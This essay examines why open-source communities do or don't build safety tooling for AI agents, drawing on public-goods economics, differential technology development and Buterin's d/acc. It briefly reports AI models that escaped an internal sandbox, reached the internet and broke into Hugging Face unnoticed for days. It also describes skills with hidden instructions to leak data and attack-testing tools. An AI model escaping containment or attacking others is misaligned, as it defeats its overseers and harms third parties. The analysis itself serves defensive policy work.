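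In the same survey, 51.65% of the 577 people who answered the question about pay were paid for open-source work, 48.7% by an employer and 2.95% from another source. Lakhani and Wolf's earlier survey had found about 40%. The rate varied widely between countries. About 64% of the Americans were paid, compared with three of the 19 respondents in India. Most paid contributors also worked on other projects without pay.

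Pay alone evidently didn't lead contributors to spend much time on security. Even if the unpaid half had spent none, the paid half would have averaged only about 4.4% of their time on it. Nagle and colleagues reported that contributors of every type did little security work.

Even the paid contributors ranked pay near the bottom of their motives. But a salary may still be what gives them time for open source, and the employer who pays it can choose what they work on, however much they enjoy learning. To predict what paid contributors will build, one needs to know what their employers want.

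No later survey discussed here updates the 2.27% figure. Nirmani and colleagues asked about motives and preferred projects, but not about how people divided their time. The figure dates from before open-source agents existed, when a security flaw in a hobby project was much less likely to give a stranger control of somebody's email.

### Why companies pay for software they give away

Companies often fund free software because it increases demand for something they sell. Economists call such products complements, like printers and ink. An open-source harness is free, but an agent needs a model to run, and most people pay for the model.

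Suppose a model company helps fund a harness that brings it 50,000 extra customers, and it makes $5 a month from each, or $250,000 in total (these numbers are also invented). It could pay ten full-time maintainers $15,000 a month each and still have $100,000 left, without charging anyone for the harness. The company benefits less from this funding if users can easily switch to a rival's model, because it is then paying for software that also brings customers to its competitors.

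The best recent evidence on such motives concerns language models rather than agent tools. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that had released open models. An interviewee from Meta said the company promoted the use of its Llama models on other firms' devices, such as phones and medical equipment. The researchers also quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on why he gave Llama away: "the more people who are using it, the more the flywheel will spin". A leaked Google memo had similarly recommended that Google "own the ecosystem" by letting open source work for it.

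Companies, like individual programmers, also wanted to be noticed. A developer at SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai bank, said that if you keep a model private, "no one will know how good your model is". A developer at Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, said some firms contributed to open projects in the hope of being mentioned in the next release. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, used its open work to recruit people who might otherwise have gone to industry.

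Sharing costs was another motive. AI Singapore, a public research programme, said it aimed to build foundations that were "70% complete", so that others could finish them for their own purposes. Smaller organisations that could never outspend the largest AI companies saw such sharing as their only way to keep up.

Paying for a project usually brought influence over it. More than 1,000 volunteers joined the BigScience Workshop, which built an open model called BLOOM. But the company Hugging Face had 12 to 45 people working on the project full time, and the company's chief scientific officer made the final decisions. Hugging Face also used what it learned to improve the website where it hosts other people's models. EleutherAI, a non-profit that makes open models and software for testing them, said it could be more relaxed because it had no interest in making others dependent on it.

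Companies probably have less control over agent tools, because almost anybody can write a skill, whereas training a large model takes computing power that few volunteers can get. Linåker and colleagues found that outsiders contributed more easily where they could work on a self-contained piece, and skills and MCP servers are highly self-contained. Company strategy should therefore explain more about the big harnesses and the shared standards than about the thousands of small tools around them.

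A company can gain by giving up control of a standard. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, then donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up within the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and Block contributed its own harness, goose. Rivals would take a risk by building products around a standard that Anthropic could change at will. Foundation control makes the standard safer for everybody to adopt, and Anthropic benefits from each new tool that its models can use. Companies that fund such foundations and send engineers to them can still steer the work. Linåker and colleagues listed influence over open standards among the usual reasons companies take part in open source.

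On this view, a company will fund safety tooling when lacking it costs them sales. A bank won't give an agent access to its accounts without logs and permission controls, so a firm that wants banks as customers has a reason to pay for both. Tencent's maintainers work on OpenClaw's security partly, presumably, because Tencent wants its own customers to trust the program. If an agent harasses someone who isn't a customer, these companies lose much less in sales, at least until the harassment becomes a scandal.

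Some of this funding could also end abruptly. Nagle and colleagues asked what happens to a project when a company suddenly withdraws its support, and suggested that companies publicly commit to supporting projects for several years at a time.

EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, which runs standard tests on language models, shows that a community can produce safety tooling when several rewards coincide. The developers needed the software themselves, to get reproducible results for their own research. Its popularity then brought recognition, and EleutherAI says thousands of organisations or projects rely on it. Companies that release models also want to show off good scores. However, most people want to know how capable a model is, and there is less demand for tests of how badly it behaves.

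### Where the explanations disagree

The accounts predict the same outcome for many tools. A popular browser tool, for example, is useful, fun to write, impressive and good for companies that sell models, so its existence doesn't favor any one account. Their predictions differ more for the following kinds of work.

| Work | Need | Enjoyment | Signalling | Company strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skill for one person's odd filing system | Yes | If it is an interesting problem | No | No |
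| A spectacular demonstration with no practical use | No | Yes | Yes | As advertising |
| A connector to a company's paid service | If a member uses the service | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| A public scanner for harmful skills | If the author worries about such skills | If catching them is a good puzzle | Yes, if the author gets credit | If customers ask for it |
| Routine review of other people's changes | For software the reviewer relies on | Rarely | Rarely | For software the company sells or depends on |

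The burst of new skills in late January 2026 doesn't show whether contributors wanted recognition or were meeting their own needs. Ling and colleagues attribute it to public excitement, and contributing to a famous project is a good way to get noticed. But thousands of people had also just installed their first agent and discovered what it couldn't do.

A tool's upkeep after release would be more revealing. People who need a tool should keep repairing it for as long as they use it, even if nobody else does. People who built one for fun or attention should lose interest once they have solved the problem or the attention has faded, leaving a registry full of skills that their authors no longer update. Company-funded tools should be well maintained until the company changes its plans, when several maintainers may leave in the same week.

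For safety tooling, the reward and need explanations disagree most about finding flaws versus fixing them. Breaking into somebody else's agent is a puzzle in which success is easy to recognise, so both enjoyment and signalling favour it. Repairing the flaw and checking that it stays repaired is duller and earns less credit. If enjoyment and signalling matter most, there should be plenty of published attacks and new scanners, but too few people reviewing code or maintaining old protections. If need matters most, the owners of agents should make the repairs themselves, at least for flaws that threaten their own files and money.

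Company strategy would produce a different imbalance, with protections for business customers coming before those for home users. OpenClaw 2.0 fits this prediction because it added stronger protections in a release aimed partly at companies, although home users got them too. A clearer test would be whether developers build a protection that home users want badly and businesses don't, such as a simple way for parents to limit what a teenager's agent can buy.

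## The view that safety tools will fall behind capabilities

Suppose a programmer who uses OpenClaw has two ideas for improving it (the numbers here are invented). The first is a feature that files her receipts. It would take her 40 hours to build and save her 60, so she builds it. The second is a safeguard that checks the agent's outgoing messages for private information. It would also take 40 hours to build, but her agent rarely leaks anything, so it would save her only 5 hours of apologising and clearing up. It would save 5,000 other people one hour each. The safeguard would therefore save 5,005 hours in total, compared with 60 for the feature, but she doesn't build it because it would take her more time than it would save her.

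She isn't unusually selfish, since the safeguard would take 35 more hours of her time than it would save her. Economists call such a safeguard a public good because everyone can use it once someone has made it. Maurer and Scotchmer (2006) argued in *Open Source Software* that programmers who write code for their own use may supply too little of such a good.

Features can have the same problem, as with the installer that was worth $60 to each of 1,000 people. Pessimists think safeguards have it far more often, because the accidents they prevent are rare for any one user and many of the people they protect don't run an agent. When the woman's agent writes to Daniel about Thursday's meeting, a check on that message might protect him, but he can't install it on her computer and probably doesn't know it's missing.

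Reputation can fill part of the gap. Sacks (2021), in *Incentives for the Over-Provision of Public Goods*, modelled goods such as open-source software, where contributors gain status and users must spend effort to adopt others' work. In the model, both features reduced free riding (using others' work without contributing), and the pursuit of status could even lead people to make too much. For example, a community might build a dozen competing scanners.

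### Waiting for somebody else

A person who would gain from a tool may wait, hoping that somebody else will build it. The economist Justin Johnson based a 2002 model on this idea, which Maurer and Scotchmer summarised. Each programmer in the model has her own cost of building a piece of software and her own benefit from having it. She multiplies the benefit by how much her work would raise the chance of the software existing, then compares the result with the cost. If there is already an even chance that somebody else will build the receipts feature, her 40 hours of work would bring her an expected benefit worth only 30 hours, so she waits.

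When everyone reasons like this, a tool that several people want may never get built. Suppose two programmers can't talk to each other, and each would gain 60 hours from a tool that takes 40 hours to build. If each builds it with a probability of one third, building and waiting both leave a programmer 20 hours better off on average. Neither has a reason to change, and the chance that nobody builds the tool is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%.

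Programmers in open communities can reduce this problem by telling each other what they are working on. If one of them writes on GitHub that she has started on the receipts feature, the others don't have to guess. This doesn't help with the safeguard, because nobody in the example would gain enough from it to build it, even knowing that nobody else will.

Johnson found that adding programmers usually makes a piece of software more likely to be written, since a newcomer may find it unusually easy to write or unusually useful. But as the group grows, the number who write code levels off, free riding increases, and the total effort stays below what would be best for everyone. A larger group makes the safeguard more likely only if it includes someone with an unusual reason or ability to build it, such as a user whose agent has already sent a client the wrong file. Hundreds of thousands of users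 may well include such a person, which is the best reason to doubt the pessimists' argument about building safeguards.

Johnson also found that splitting a project into modules can rescue it, because people can choose the parts they are best placed to write. But nobody may choose one of those parts. If the program can't run without it, everybody notices and somebody may reluctantly write it. A harness runs without a permission check, so the project can continue for years without one.

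### Best shots and weakest links

Some protections depend on one person's work, and others on everybody's. The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew this distinction in 1983, and Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied it to the security of computer systems. Varian compared such a system to a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the builders' combined work, or on its lowest point, where an attacker can climb over. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

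| Kind of shared good | What sets its level | Whose effort decides it | Example for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Everybody's work added together | The person with the most to gain for the cost | Reading through the skills in a registry |
| Best shot | The single best contribution | The person with the most to gain for the cost | A scanner that anyone can copy |
| Weakest link | The least careful person's effort | The person with the least to gain for the cost | Keeping the passwords to a shared workspace secret |

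In Varian's model, person *i* puts in effort *xᵢ* at a cost of *cᵢ* per unit and receives a benefit *vᵢ* if the system works. The system works with probability *P*(*F*), where *F* is the sum, the maximum or the minimum of everyone's efforts. Each person therefore tries to make this as large as possible:

*P*(*F*) × *vᵢ* − *cᵢxᵢ*

The formula contains only that person's own benefit. Suppose that a safeguard works with probability 1 − e^(−*x*/10) after *x* hours of work, and that each user saves 20 hours if it works. One user acting for herself stops after about 7 hours, when the safeguard works half the time, because an eighth hour of work would save her less than an hour on average. For 1,000 such users together, the best total is about 76 hours, after which the safeguard would fail only once in 2,000 times. If another 1,000 users arrive, the best total rises further, but each user acting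 for herself still stops after about 7 hours.

The work may also fall to someone less skilled at it. A security engineer might write the safeguard four times as fast as a bookkeeper, but if the bookkeeper has ten times as much to lose, she writes it and the engineer free rides. People can also avoid the work by moving first. Varian showed that when one person visibly commits to doing nothing, the other may have to do everything, and the system is no more reliable and sometimes less. A company that releases a harness without a sandbox has put its users in this position.

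Weakest-link goods, where safety depends on the least careful member, work better when people are alike. Nobody gains by being more careful than that member, but if care takes the same effort and brings the same benefit for everyone, they can all settle on the level that is best for the group. When the effort differs from person to person, a larger group is less safe because it is more likely to include someone who finds taking care a burden. If safety depends on the group's total effort instead, a larger group is safer because it is more likely to include someone who finds the work easy.

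Laboratory experiments support part of this theory. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected people to free ride most with best-shot goods and least with weakest-link goods, and their results strongly confirmed this. They also noted that people generally free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. Agent users may do worse than people in a laboratory, since someone who skips an update may not know that others depend on her.

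A shortage of effort does more harm when there are attackers. In another version of Varian's model, a defender competes with an attacker, and the result depends on what each has at stake relative to the cost of effort. If the defender has more at stake, the attacker gives up. If the attacker has more at stake, the defender has to work as hard as possible while the attacks continue. Suppose an hour's work costs everyone the same. A thief who could gain the equivalent of 100 hours from stolen passwords would have the advantage over a user who stood to lose 5, but no chance against 5,001 users who acted together and stood to lose 5,005 hours between them.

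### One person builds it, but everyone has to install it

Creating a safeguard is usually a best-shot problem, because everybody can copy one good version. Adopting it can be a weakest-link problem. A user can protect her own files by installing the safeguard, whatever other people do. But a stranger like Daniel is protected only if everyone whose agents contact him has installed it, including the careless people.

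Suppose 100 people share a workspace, and one unprotected agent is enough to let an intruder in. If each person has a 0.9 probability of installing the safeguard, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 install it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. On average, ten people won't have it. Even if each person's probability rises to 0.99, the chance that everyone is protected is 37%.

Real users don't decide independently. Nearly everyone will have a safeguard that the harness turns on by default, but most people may never hear of one that requires a separate download. Many harms also come in degrees. If each unprotected agent sends its own unwanted messages, protecting 90 agents out of 100 does a lot of good. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treated Hirshleifer's two cases as the extremes of a range, and most agent safeguards probably lie between them.

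The people who don't install a safeguard may also be the ones who most need it. If 90 out of 100 users install it, but the other ten are careless and each cause five times as much harm as a careful user, the safeguard removes only 64% of the harm.

Total-effort and weakest-link problems may need different legal rules. Varian found that when the outcome depends on everyone's total effort, the law should charge the cost of a failure to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. When the outcome depends on the weakest link, a court would have to set a standard of care and make anyone who fell below it pay.

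### Important software in poor repair

In 2014, a flaw called Heartbleed became public in OpenSSL, the software that encrypts most secure web traffic. The flaw led to the theft of millions of health records. OpenSSL had only four core developers at the time, all volunteers. *Underproduction* (Champion and Hill, 2021) uses OpenSSL as its example of underproduced software, meaning software whose quality is low for its importance. The paper tries to measure how common such software is.

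They studied Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system that distributes open-source programs in packages. For each of 21,902 packages, they measured importance by the number of installations, using data from 201,484 computers whose owners had agreed to share it. They measured quality by how quickly the community resolved bugs, taking account of how serious each bug was and including bugs that were still open. They then ranked the packages on both measures, from lowest to highest, and calculated

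*U* = log(importance rank ÷ quality rank)

A package with the same rank for importance and quality has a *U* of zero. One that ranks 20,000th for importance but 2,000th for quality has a *U* of about 2.3, because the first rank is ten times the second. This suggests that the package gets less care than it should.

Champion and Hill found at least 4,327 underproduced packages, about one in five, counting only those where the whole 95% range of their estimate was above zero. Two thirds of all packages had ten or fewer bug reports, so many of the estimates were too uncertain to classify. As a check, they looked at how often somebody other than a package's usual maintainer had updated it, which Debian treats as a warning sign. Their model predicted about 0.05 such updates for a package with a *U* of zero and 0.5 for one of the most underproduced. They acknowledged that the check isn't fully independent,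 because popular packages with slow maintainers attract outside help.

This is good evidence that what volunteers choose to do often differs from what users need, but it is weaker evidence about safety. Of the 30 most underproduced packages, 19 were for desktop use, and the worst was a program that manages a computer's power settings. Debian's contributors fixed the most serious class of bugs, which includes security problems, much faster than ordinary ones. Debian has to fix these bugs before it publishes its next stable version, which may partly explain the difference.

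The method also can't measure how bad the underproduced packages are. It compares ranks, so some packages would still rank below others of similar importance even if all 21,902 were excellent. Debian has also existed since 1993, so its problems may differ from those of a year-old agent project.

### Paying for the safeguards that nobody will build

If open-source communities leave valuable safeguards unbuilt, someone else could pay for them. Differential technological development, the idea of building protections before the dangerous technologies they guard against, gives a reason to do this early. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* starts from Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, unless technological progress more or less stops. If so, society can't avoid dangerous technologies forever, but it may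 be able to influence which protections are ready when they arrive.

Bans are the obvious alternative. Sandberg reviewed many of them and concluded that they tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can enforce the decision. An international ban on blinding laser weapons has met little resistance, partly because interest in them was low. In the 1990s, the US government tried to stop advanced encryption from spreading, but largely failed because code crosses borders easily. Agent tools are more like encryption than lasers, because a harmful skill can be a page of text that its author can repost under another name an hour after a registry removes it.

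Restraint is even harder when there are many developers. Suppose 50 people could each publish a tool that would do more harm than good, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to do so. The chance that at least one publishes it is 64%. Sandberg pointed out that the same logic helps safeguards. A useful safeguard will still get built if only one funder sees its value and pays for it.

Sandberg described three types of protective technology. Safety technologies change the risky technology itself, as a harness does when it asks for approval before sending a message. Defensive technologies protect people from its effects without changing it, like a filter on Daniel's inbox that catches unwanted messages from agents. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, so a calendar tool that can only suggest new times could replace one with full control of the woman's account. Defensive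 tools partly avoid the problem of careless users, because Daniel can install the filter himself.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Differential technology development* that using the approach requires people to be able to anticipate what a technology will do and to change how early it arrives relative to others. They judged that both are sometimes possible.

The second condition is why the argument favours neglected safeguards. Imagine a funder with $2,000, enough to hire a programmer for 40 hours. If she spends it on the receipts feature, the feature arrives perhaps a few weeks sooner, since its user would have built it anyway. If she spends it on the message check, 5,001 people save 5,005 hours. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* similarly argued that in 2002 a million dollars could have greatly increased research on threats to humanity's survival, but would have made almost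 no difference if spent on world peace. Sandberg suggested that being unglamorous is often a good sign in a project, presumably because few other people will be working on it.

A funder looking for such projects should therefore ask who gains most from a safeguard, as well as how much everybody gains. If one company would lose millions without it, that company will probably pay for it.

### Does it matter which comes first?

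Software spreads quickly, so a late safeguard might do nearly as much good as an early one. If users lose 500 hours a month to leaked messages, they lose 2,000 hours before a message check that is four months late arrives, but the check works just as well from then on. Sandbrink and colleagues argued in the first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. This makes it seem less important for safeguards to come before capabilities, and it means that a funder who has missed the start shouldn't give up.

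Delay matters more when the harm is permanent. If an agent publishes someone's diary, nobody can make the strangers who read it forget it, and improving a bank's checks won't bring back money that a thief has already taken.

A safeguard added late may also fail because people have already built systems that depend on not having it. Sandberg gave the example of code locks on American nuclear weapons, which the United States began to introduce in the 1960s. The military resented them, adoption lagged for years, and officers may have set the codes to all zeros. Something similar could happen with agents on a smaller scale. If thousands of skills depend on an agent being able to send messages freely, a new approval step will interrupt all of them, and many users will turn it off.

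The order therefore matters a great deal for a harness's permissions and default settings, because other people's tools come to depend on them. It matters much less for a scanner that checks skills from outside, which can be added later without anyone having to rewrite anything.

Acting early also has a drawback, because people know least about a technology's dangers when it is new. Sandberg warned that the approach works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. People can use a browser tool to book a dentist or harass a journalist, so someone funding safeguards in its first month could easily prepare for the wrong problem. But Sandberg added that people who disagree about a technology's consequences often agree more about what would make it safer.

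### Would safer agents just mean more agents?

The other objection is that safeguards make people more willing to use risky technology. Nielsen (2025) argued in *ASI existential risk* that much well-intentioned work on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Similarly, a company that wouldn't give an agent access to its customer records might do so once it had a good sandbox.

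*Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to limit its risks. In the model, when the states are only moderately hostile, the lagging state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If risk is part of what deters a state or a company from deploying a technology, reducing that risk could lead it to deploy sooner.

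Whether total harm rises depends on how much use grows. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 2% chance of harming a stranger in a year, which means about 20 incidents, and a safeguard halves that risk. If people respond by running 1,500 agents, there will be about 15 incidents, but if they run 3,000, there will be about 30. In general, when a safeguard removes a share *r* of the risk per agent, total harm rises only if use grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *r*). That factor is two for a safeguard that removes half the risk and ten for one that removes 90%, so the objection is most serious for weak safeguards. The extra use also has benefits to weigh against any extra harm.

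A safeguard's effect on risk also depends on whom it protects. A sandbox for the owner's files makes it safer for her to leave the agent running overnight, but it doesn't protect strangers the agent might contact. Her own risk falls, so she uses the agent more, and other people bear the added risk. A check that protects strangers gives her much less reason to use the agent more, because it doesn't lower her own risk. If communities mostly build protection for their own members, as the user-innovation research predicts, their safeguards will often be like the sandbox.

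## The view that open communities supply their own defences

The programmer who didn't build the message check had a good reason, since it would have taken her 40 hours and saved her five. Optimists about open source would point out that if the harness is open, other people could build the check, such as a graduate student writing a thesis on leaks or a security company that wants publicity. Only one of them has to do it well, because everybody else can copy the result. If the harness is closed, its owner has to agree to add the check, however many other people want it.

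### Many readers

Eric Raymond made the best-known argument for openness in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay he first presented in 1997: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A flaw that baffles one programmer may be obvious to another, so a project with enough testers and programmers should find and fix most of its flaws quickly.

Suppose a skill contains a hidden instruction to send the user's diary to a stranger, and each person who reads the skill has a 1% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one reader notices is about 3% with three readers and 95% with 300.

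This defence works only if people actually read the skill, though. The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL's public code for about two years before researchers at Google and at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently. Heartbleed doesn't refute Raymond, who did say "enough" eyeballs, but it shows that very few people may read the code of a program with millions of users.

Attackers can read public code too. If 20 defenders and five attackers are looking for the same flaw, and each is equally likely to find it first, a defender will do so 80% of the time. The odds are the same for a closed program with four defenders on its staff and one attacker outside. On this simple model, publishing the closed program's code improves the defenders' odds only if it attracts more than four new defenders for every new attacker.

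AI models are making it much easier for both attackers and maintainers to read code for flaws. According to *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), an article on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, today's models, including open ones, are getting very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Such models could help with the shortage of readers that left Heartbleed in place for so long. Maintainers also have an advantage over attackers because they can check new code before they publish it.

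Raymond's argument works better for the software around a model than for the model itself. An open model is usually a file of billions of numbers, called weights. People can download them but can't read them as they would a program. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

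Open models do allow some kinds of inspection. *Open Source and the Future of AI* (Carter and Hermansen, 2026) reports on a forum that the Linux Foundation held for industry leaders in February. Participants noted that open models let auditors see the reasoning a model writes out, which companies often hide as a trade secret. They also considered inspectable code a basic security requirement for agents on people's own computers, because running an agent without being able to see its instructions is dangerous. But they warned that the methods agents use to communicate with each other lacked almost all the usual protections, such as encryption and identity checks. Much of this technology is open, so anyone could have noticed the gap, but nobody was obliged to fix it.

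### Changing the software without asking

Openness also lets defenders change a tool or use it in ways its maker didn't plan for. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal tests escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that no OpenAI employee had directed the attack, and that none knew about it for several days.

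Hugging Face's investigation then ran into the safety restrictions on Anthropic's model. According to ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*, Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Beijing laboratory Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The model analysed the attack records without refusing. Because it ran locally, Hugging Face did not have to send the stolen passwords in those records to an outside company.

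This is the best recent example for the optimists, because the defenders needed something at short notice and got it without having to ask anybody. A closed company could have solved part of the problem by giving trusted investigators an unrestricted model, but letting them run it on their own machines would have been harder. Attackers can also run GLM 5.2 without restrictions, so the example shows that open models help defenders, but not that they help defenders more than attackers.

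Days after the attack became public, Nvidia and dozens of other companies announced the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open tools for cyber defence. Akamai, a member that sells security services, said the alliance had more than 50 members and argued that good defence requires open models. Many of the same companies had just signed a letter urging the American government not to ban open models. They have commercial reasons to want openness. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that such models run on. The alliance may well produce useful tools, but in the announcement its members only promised to build them.

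Lambert and Xu (2026) made a broader case for openness in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, describing open source as "safe, secure" and good for economic growth. The software company Red Hat predicted that open models, open harnesses and transparent sandboxes would prove the most secure foundation for computing, as it believes Linux did. *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, from Joshua Saxe's newsletter, makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. It argues that turning powerful models into reliable defences is hard, unglamorous work that will go better if hobbyists, students and professors can take part. Academics, for example, did much of the early work on fuzzing, a way of finding flaws by feeding a program strange inputs. This argument supports wide access, which a company could also provide to a closed model.

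People adapt agents mostly by changing the harness, the software around the model. In an essay published by O'Reilly, the programmer Addy Osmani said that the people he works with rewrite this software constantly, but that almost none of them change a model's weights. The essay also describes Pi, an open harness whose creator, Mario Zechner, gave it a "/quit" command. When users kept asking for "/exit" instead, as in other agents, he refused and suggested that they ask Pi to add the command to their own copies. A user could add an approval step before every message in the same way, or remove one.

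Brendan Long runs Anthropic's coding agent in a harness he wrote himself, without the protection of permission prompts, as he explained in *My Paranoid Coding Machine Setup* (2026). He worried that the agent might accidentally delete his files or install malware that stole his passwords. In November 2026 he finished moving all his agents into a virtual machine, a simulated computer with only limited access to the real one, and published the design for others to learn from.

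Long's setup mostly protects Long, as von Hippel's account would predict. His agents can still reach the internet and use his accounts on other services, because their work requires it. The virtual machine wouldn't stop one of them from pestering a stranger.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has turned the case for open defences into a broader philosophy. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that technology has done people enormous good, but that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't automatically lead to the right direction. He proposed "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

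Buterin acknowledged that this resembles differential technological development, but he added the condition that protection shouldn't depend on a small group holding great power, because that group might become the danger. His favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains make it easy to defend. He thinks this is partly why it has been able to leave so much power to its regions.

He also separated cyber defence, where reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, from what he called info defence, where they may not. Both matter for agents. Everyone would want a scanner to catch a skill that steals passwords. But if an agent writes to Daniel four times about Thursday's meeting, the woman may consider the messages helpful reminders while he considers them spam, and whoever designs a filter has to choose between those views.

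In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explained what goes wrong when people accept only part of the philosophy. If they decentralise technology without favouring defence, attackers may keep the advantage until somebody takes permanent control by offering protection. If they build defences under central control, everybody depends on the people at the centre. If they try to stop progress, whoever cheats gets ahead. The first warning was partly aimed at his own allies, since he thought many enthusiasts for decentralised AI neglected defence. On his view, publishing an agent's code isn't enough to make the world safer.

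Buterin wanted people to build tools that are naturally more useful for protecting than for destroying. A sandbox clearly meets this standard, because an attacker gains little from limiting what his own agent can reach. A program that tests attacks on a model less clearly meets it, because it shows the same weaknesses to an owner and an intruder. An open scanner helps defenders, but someone writing a harmful skill can run it in private and rewrite the skill until the scanner finds nothing. The scanner will still catch careless attackers and make the others work harder.

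Buterin's most recent essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), applied the idea to the race between AI companies. He criticised a plan in which safety-minded companies build the most powerful AI first, work on making it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. He objected that everybody in such a race can believe they are the good side. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reported that he would rather spread defensive AI tools widely, so that no single organisation has a decisive advantage, and that he sympathises with laboratories that release open models.

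Whether this is convincing depends largely on which danger seems worse. People who mostly fear a company or government with unchecked power have good reason to want strong tools to be widely available, but that availability will worry those who mostly fear a few reckless people among millions of users. Buterin claimed only medium confidence in his argument.

Buterin doesn't expect volunteers to supply the defences unpaid, either. In the 2025 essay, he called public funding for shared projects "essential", because giving up central control rules out many of the usual ways to make money. He had helped design one such funding system, and he reported a common criticism that it funded visible applications but not the background software they relied on. He therefore agrees with the pessimists about incentives, even though he is the best-known advocate of open defences.

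### Who built the open safety tools

Developers have published many open safety tools, and their origins offer a rough test of the optimists' view. One of the clearest cases is TransformerLens, a library of ready-made code for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. After leaving Anthropic, where he had worked on interpretability, Neel Nanda began independent research and found the public tools frustrating, so he wrote his own in 2022 and shared it. Other researchers have since maintained and extended it.

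The table compares TransformerLens with other well-known tools.

| Tool | What it is for | Who started it | Main backing | Who needs it most directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness | Running standard tests on language models | EleutherAI | EleutherAI and outside contributors | Researchers and model makers |
| Inspect | Testing models and agents, with sandboxes for risky tasks | UK AI Security Institute, 2024 | British government | The institute and other evaluators |
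| TransformerLens | Studying a model's internal calculations | Neel Nanda, 2022 | Individual researchers and maintainers | Interpretability researchers |
| nnsight | Studying and changing those calculations, including in very large models | Researchers at Northeastern University | US National Science Foundation | Interpretability researchers |
| garak | Trying many known attacks on a model | Leon Derczynski, 2023 | Nvidia | Security testers |
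| PyRIT | Automating attacks on AI systems | Microsoft's AI testing team, public since 2024 | Microsoft | That team and other testers |
| Skill Scanner | Checking skills for harmful instructions and code | Cisco, 2026 | Cisco | People who install skills |
| Agent Scan | Checking MCP servers and skills | Invariant Labs, 2025, under the name MCP-scan | Snyk, which bought Invariant | People who install tools |
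| ROOST's tools | Helping online services find and review harmful content | A coalition launched in 2025 | Charitable foundations and technology companies | Online services and their users |

Researchers and professional testers built most of these tools for their own work. Von Hippel would count even some of the large organisations behind them as users. PyRIT began as scripts that Microsoft's testers used on the company's own products, and the AI Security Institute needed something like Inspect to do its job.

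Volunteers can easily contribute to such tools because they can add the part they need. A researcher who invents a new test can implement it in EleutherAI's harness, and other people will use and cite it. Outsiders also contribute tests to Inspect's companion collection.

The tools that mainly protect other people have a different history. Security companies supply the two scanners. They may want to protect the public, but a free scanner also advertises their paid products and helps them learn about new attacks. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) depends on donations from foundations and technology companies, though some of its software began as user innovation. The chat service Discord, for example, built Osprey to investigate abuse on its own platform. The donations help turn a tool made for one large company into one that a small forum with no engineers to spare can use.

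The record therefore supports a version of the expected pattern in which people build safety tools when they need them for their own work, whether they are volunteers, civil servants or employees. Tools that protect other people usually need funding from a company, a government or a donor. But institutions also fund tools that people built for their own work, such as garak, which began as one academic's project and now belongs to Nvidia.

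The origins of nine tools don't show how much of the work volunteers do, because a company may write nearly all of an open project or very little of it. They also don't show how active each project was in late 2026. The selection favours successful tools, since a safety tool that its author abandoned after a month is unlikely to become well known.

Many of these tools also serve more than one purpose. EleutherAI's harness measures what models can do, which helps companies make them more capable as well as safer. Carter and Hermansen described OpenEnv, a project from Hugging Face and the developers of the AI software PyTorch for building isolated environments. People can use it to watch how an agent behaves before they deploy it. A company could use the same environment to train the agent to do more, so a count of open safety tools will include some that also build capabilities.

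### Tools that nobody installs

The main objection to the optimists is that a tool protects people only if someone uses it. The woman with the Thursday meeting benefits from Inspect only if whoever made her model ran good tests and acted on the results. She could scan the rescheduling skill herself, but she would have to know that scanners exist, install one and understand its report. Most people who download a calendar skill just to move a meeting are unlikely to do that, and the scanner might still miss something.

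Defenders of openness can answer that she shouldn't have to do any of this. A registry can scan every skill before listing it, and a harness can turn on its sandbox by default. Carter and Hermansen reported that the developers of the Model Context Protocol were working to build safeguards into the standard. The forum also recommended adding security checks for agents to the scorecards already used to judge open-source projects. If one open scanner is good enough, every registry can adopt it without paying for a licence.

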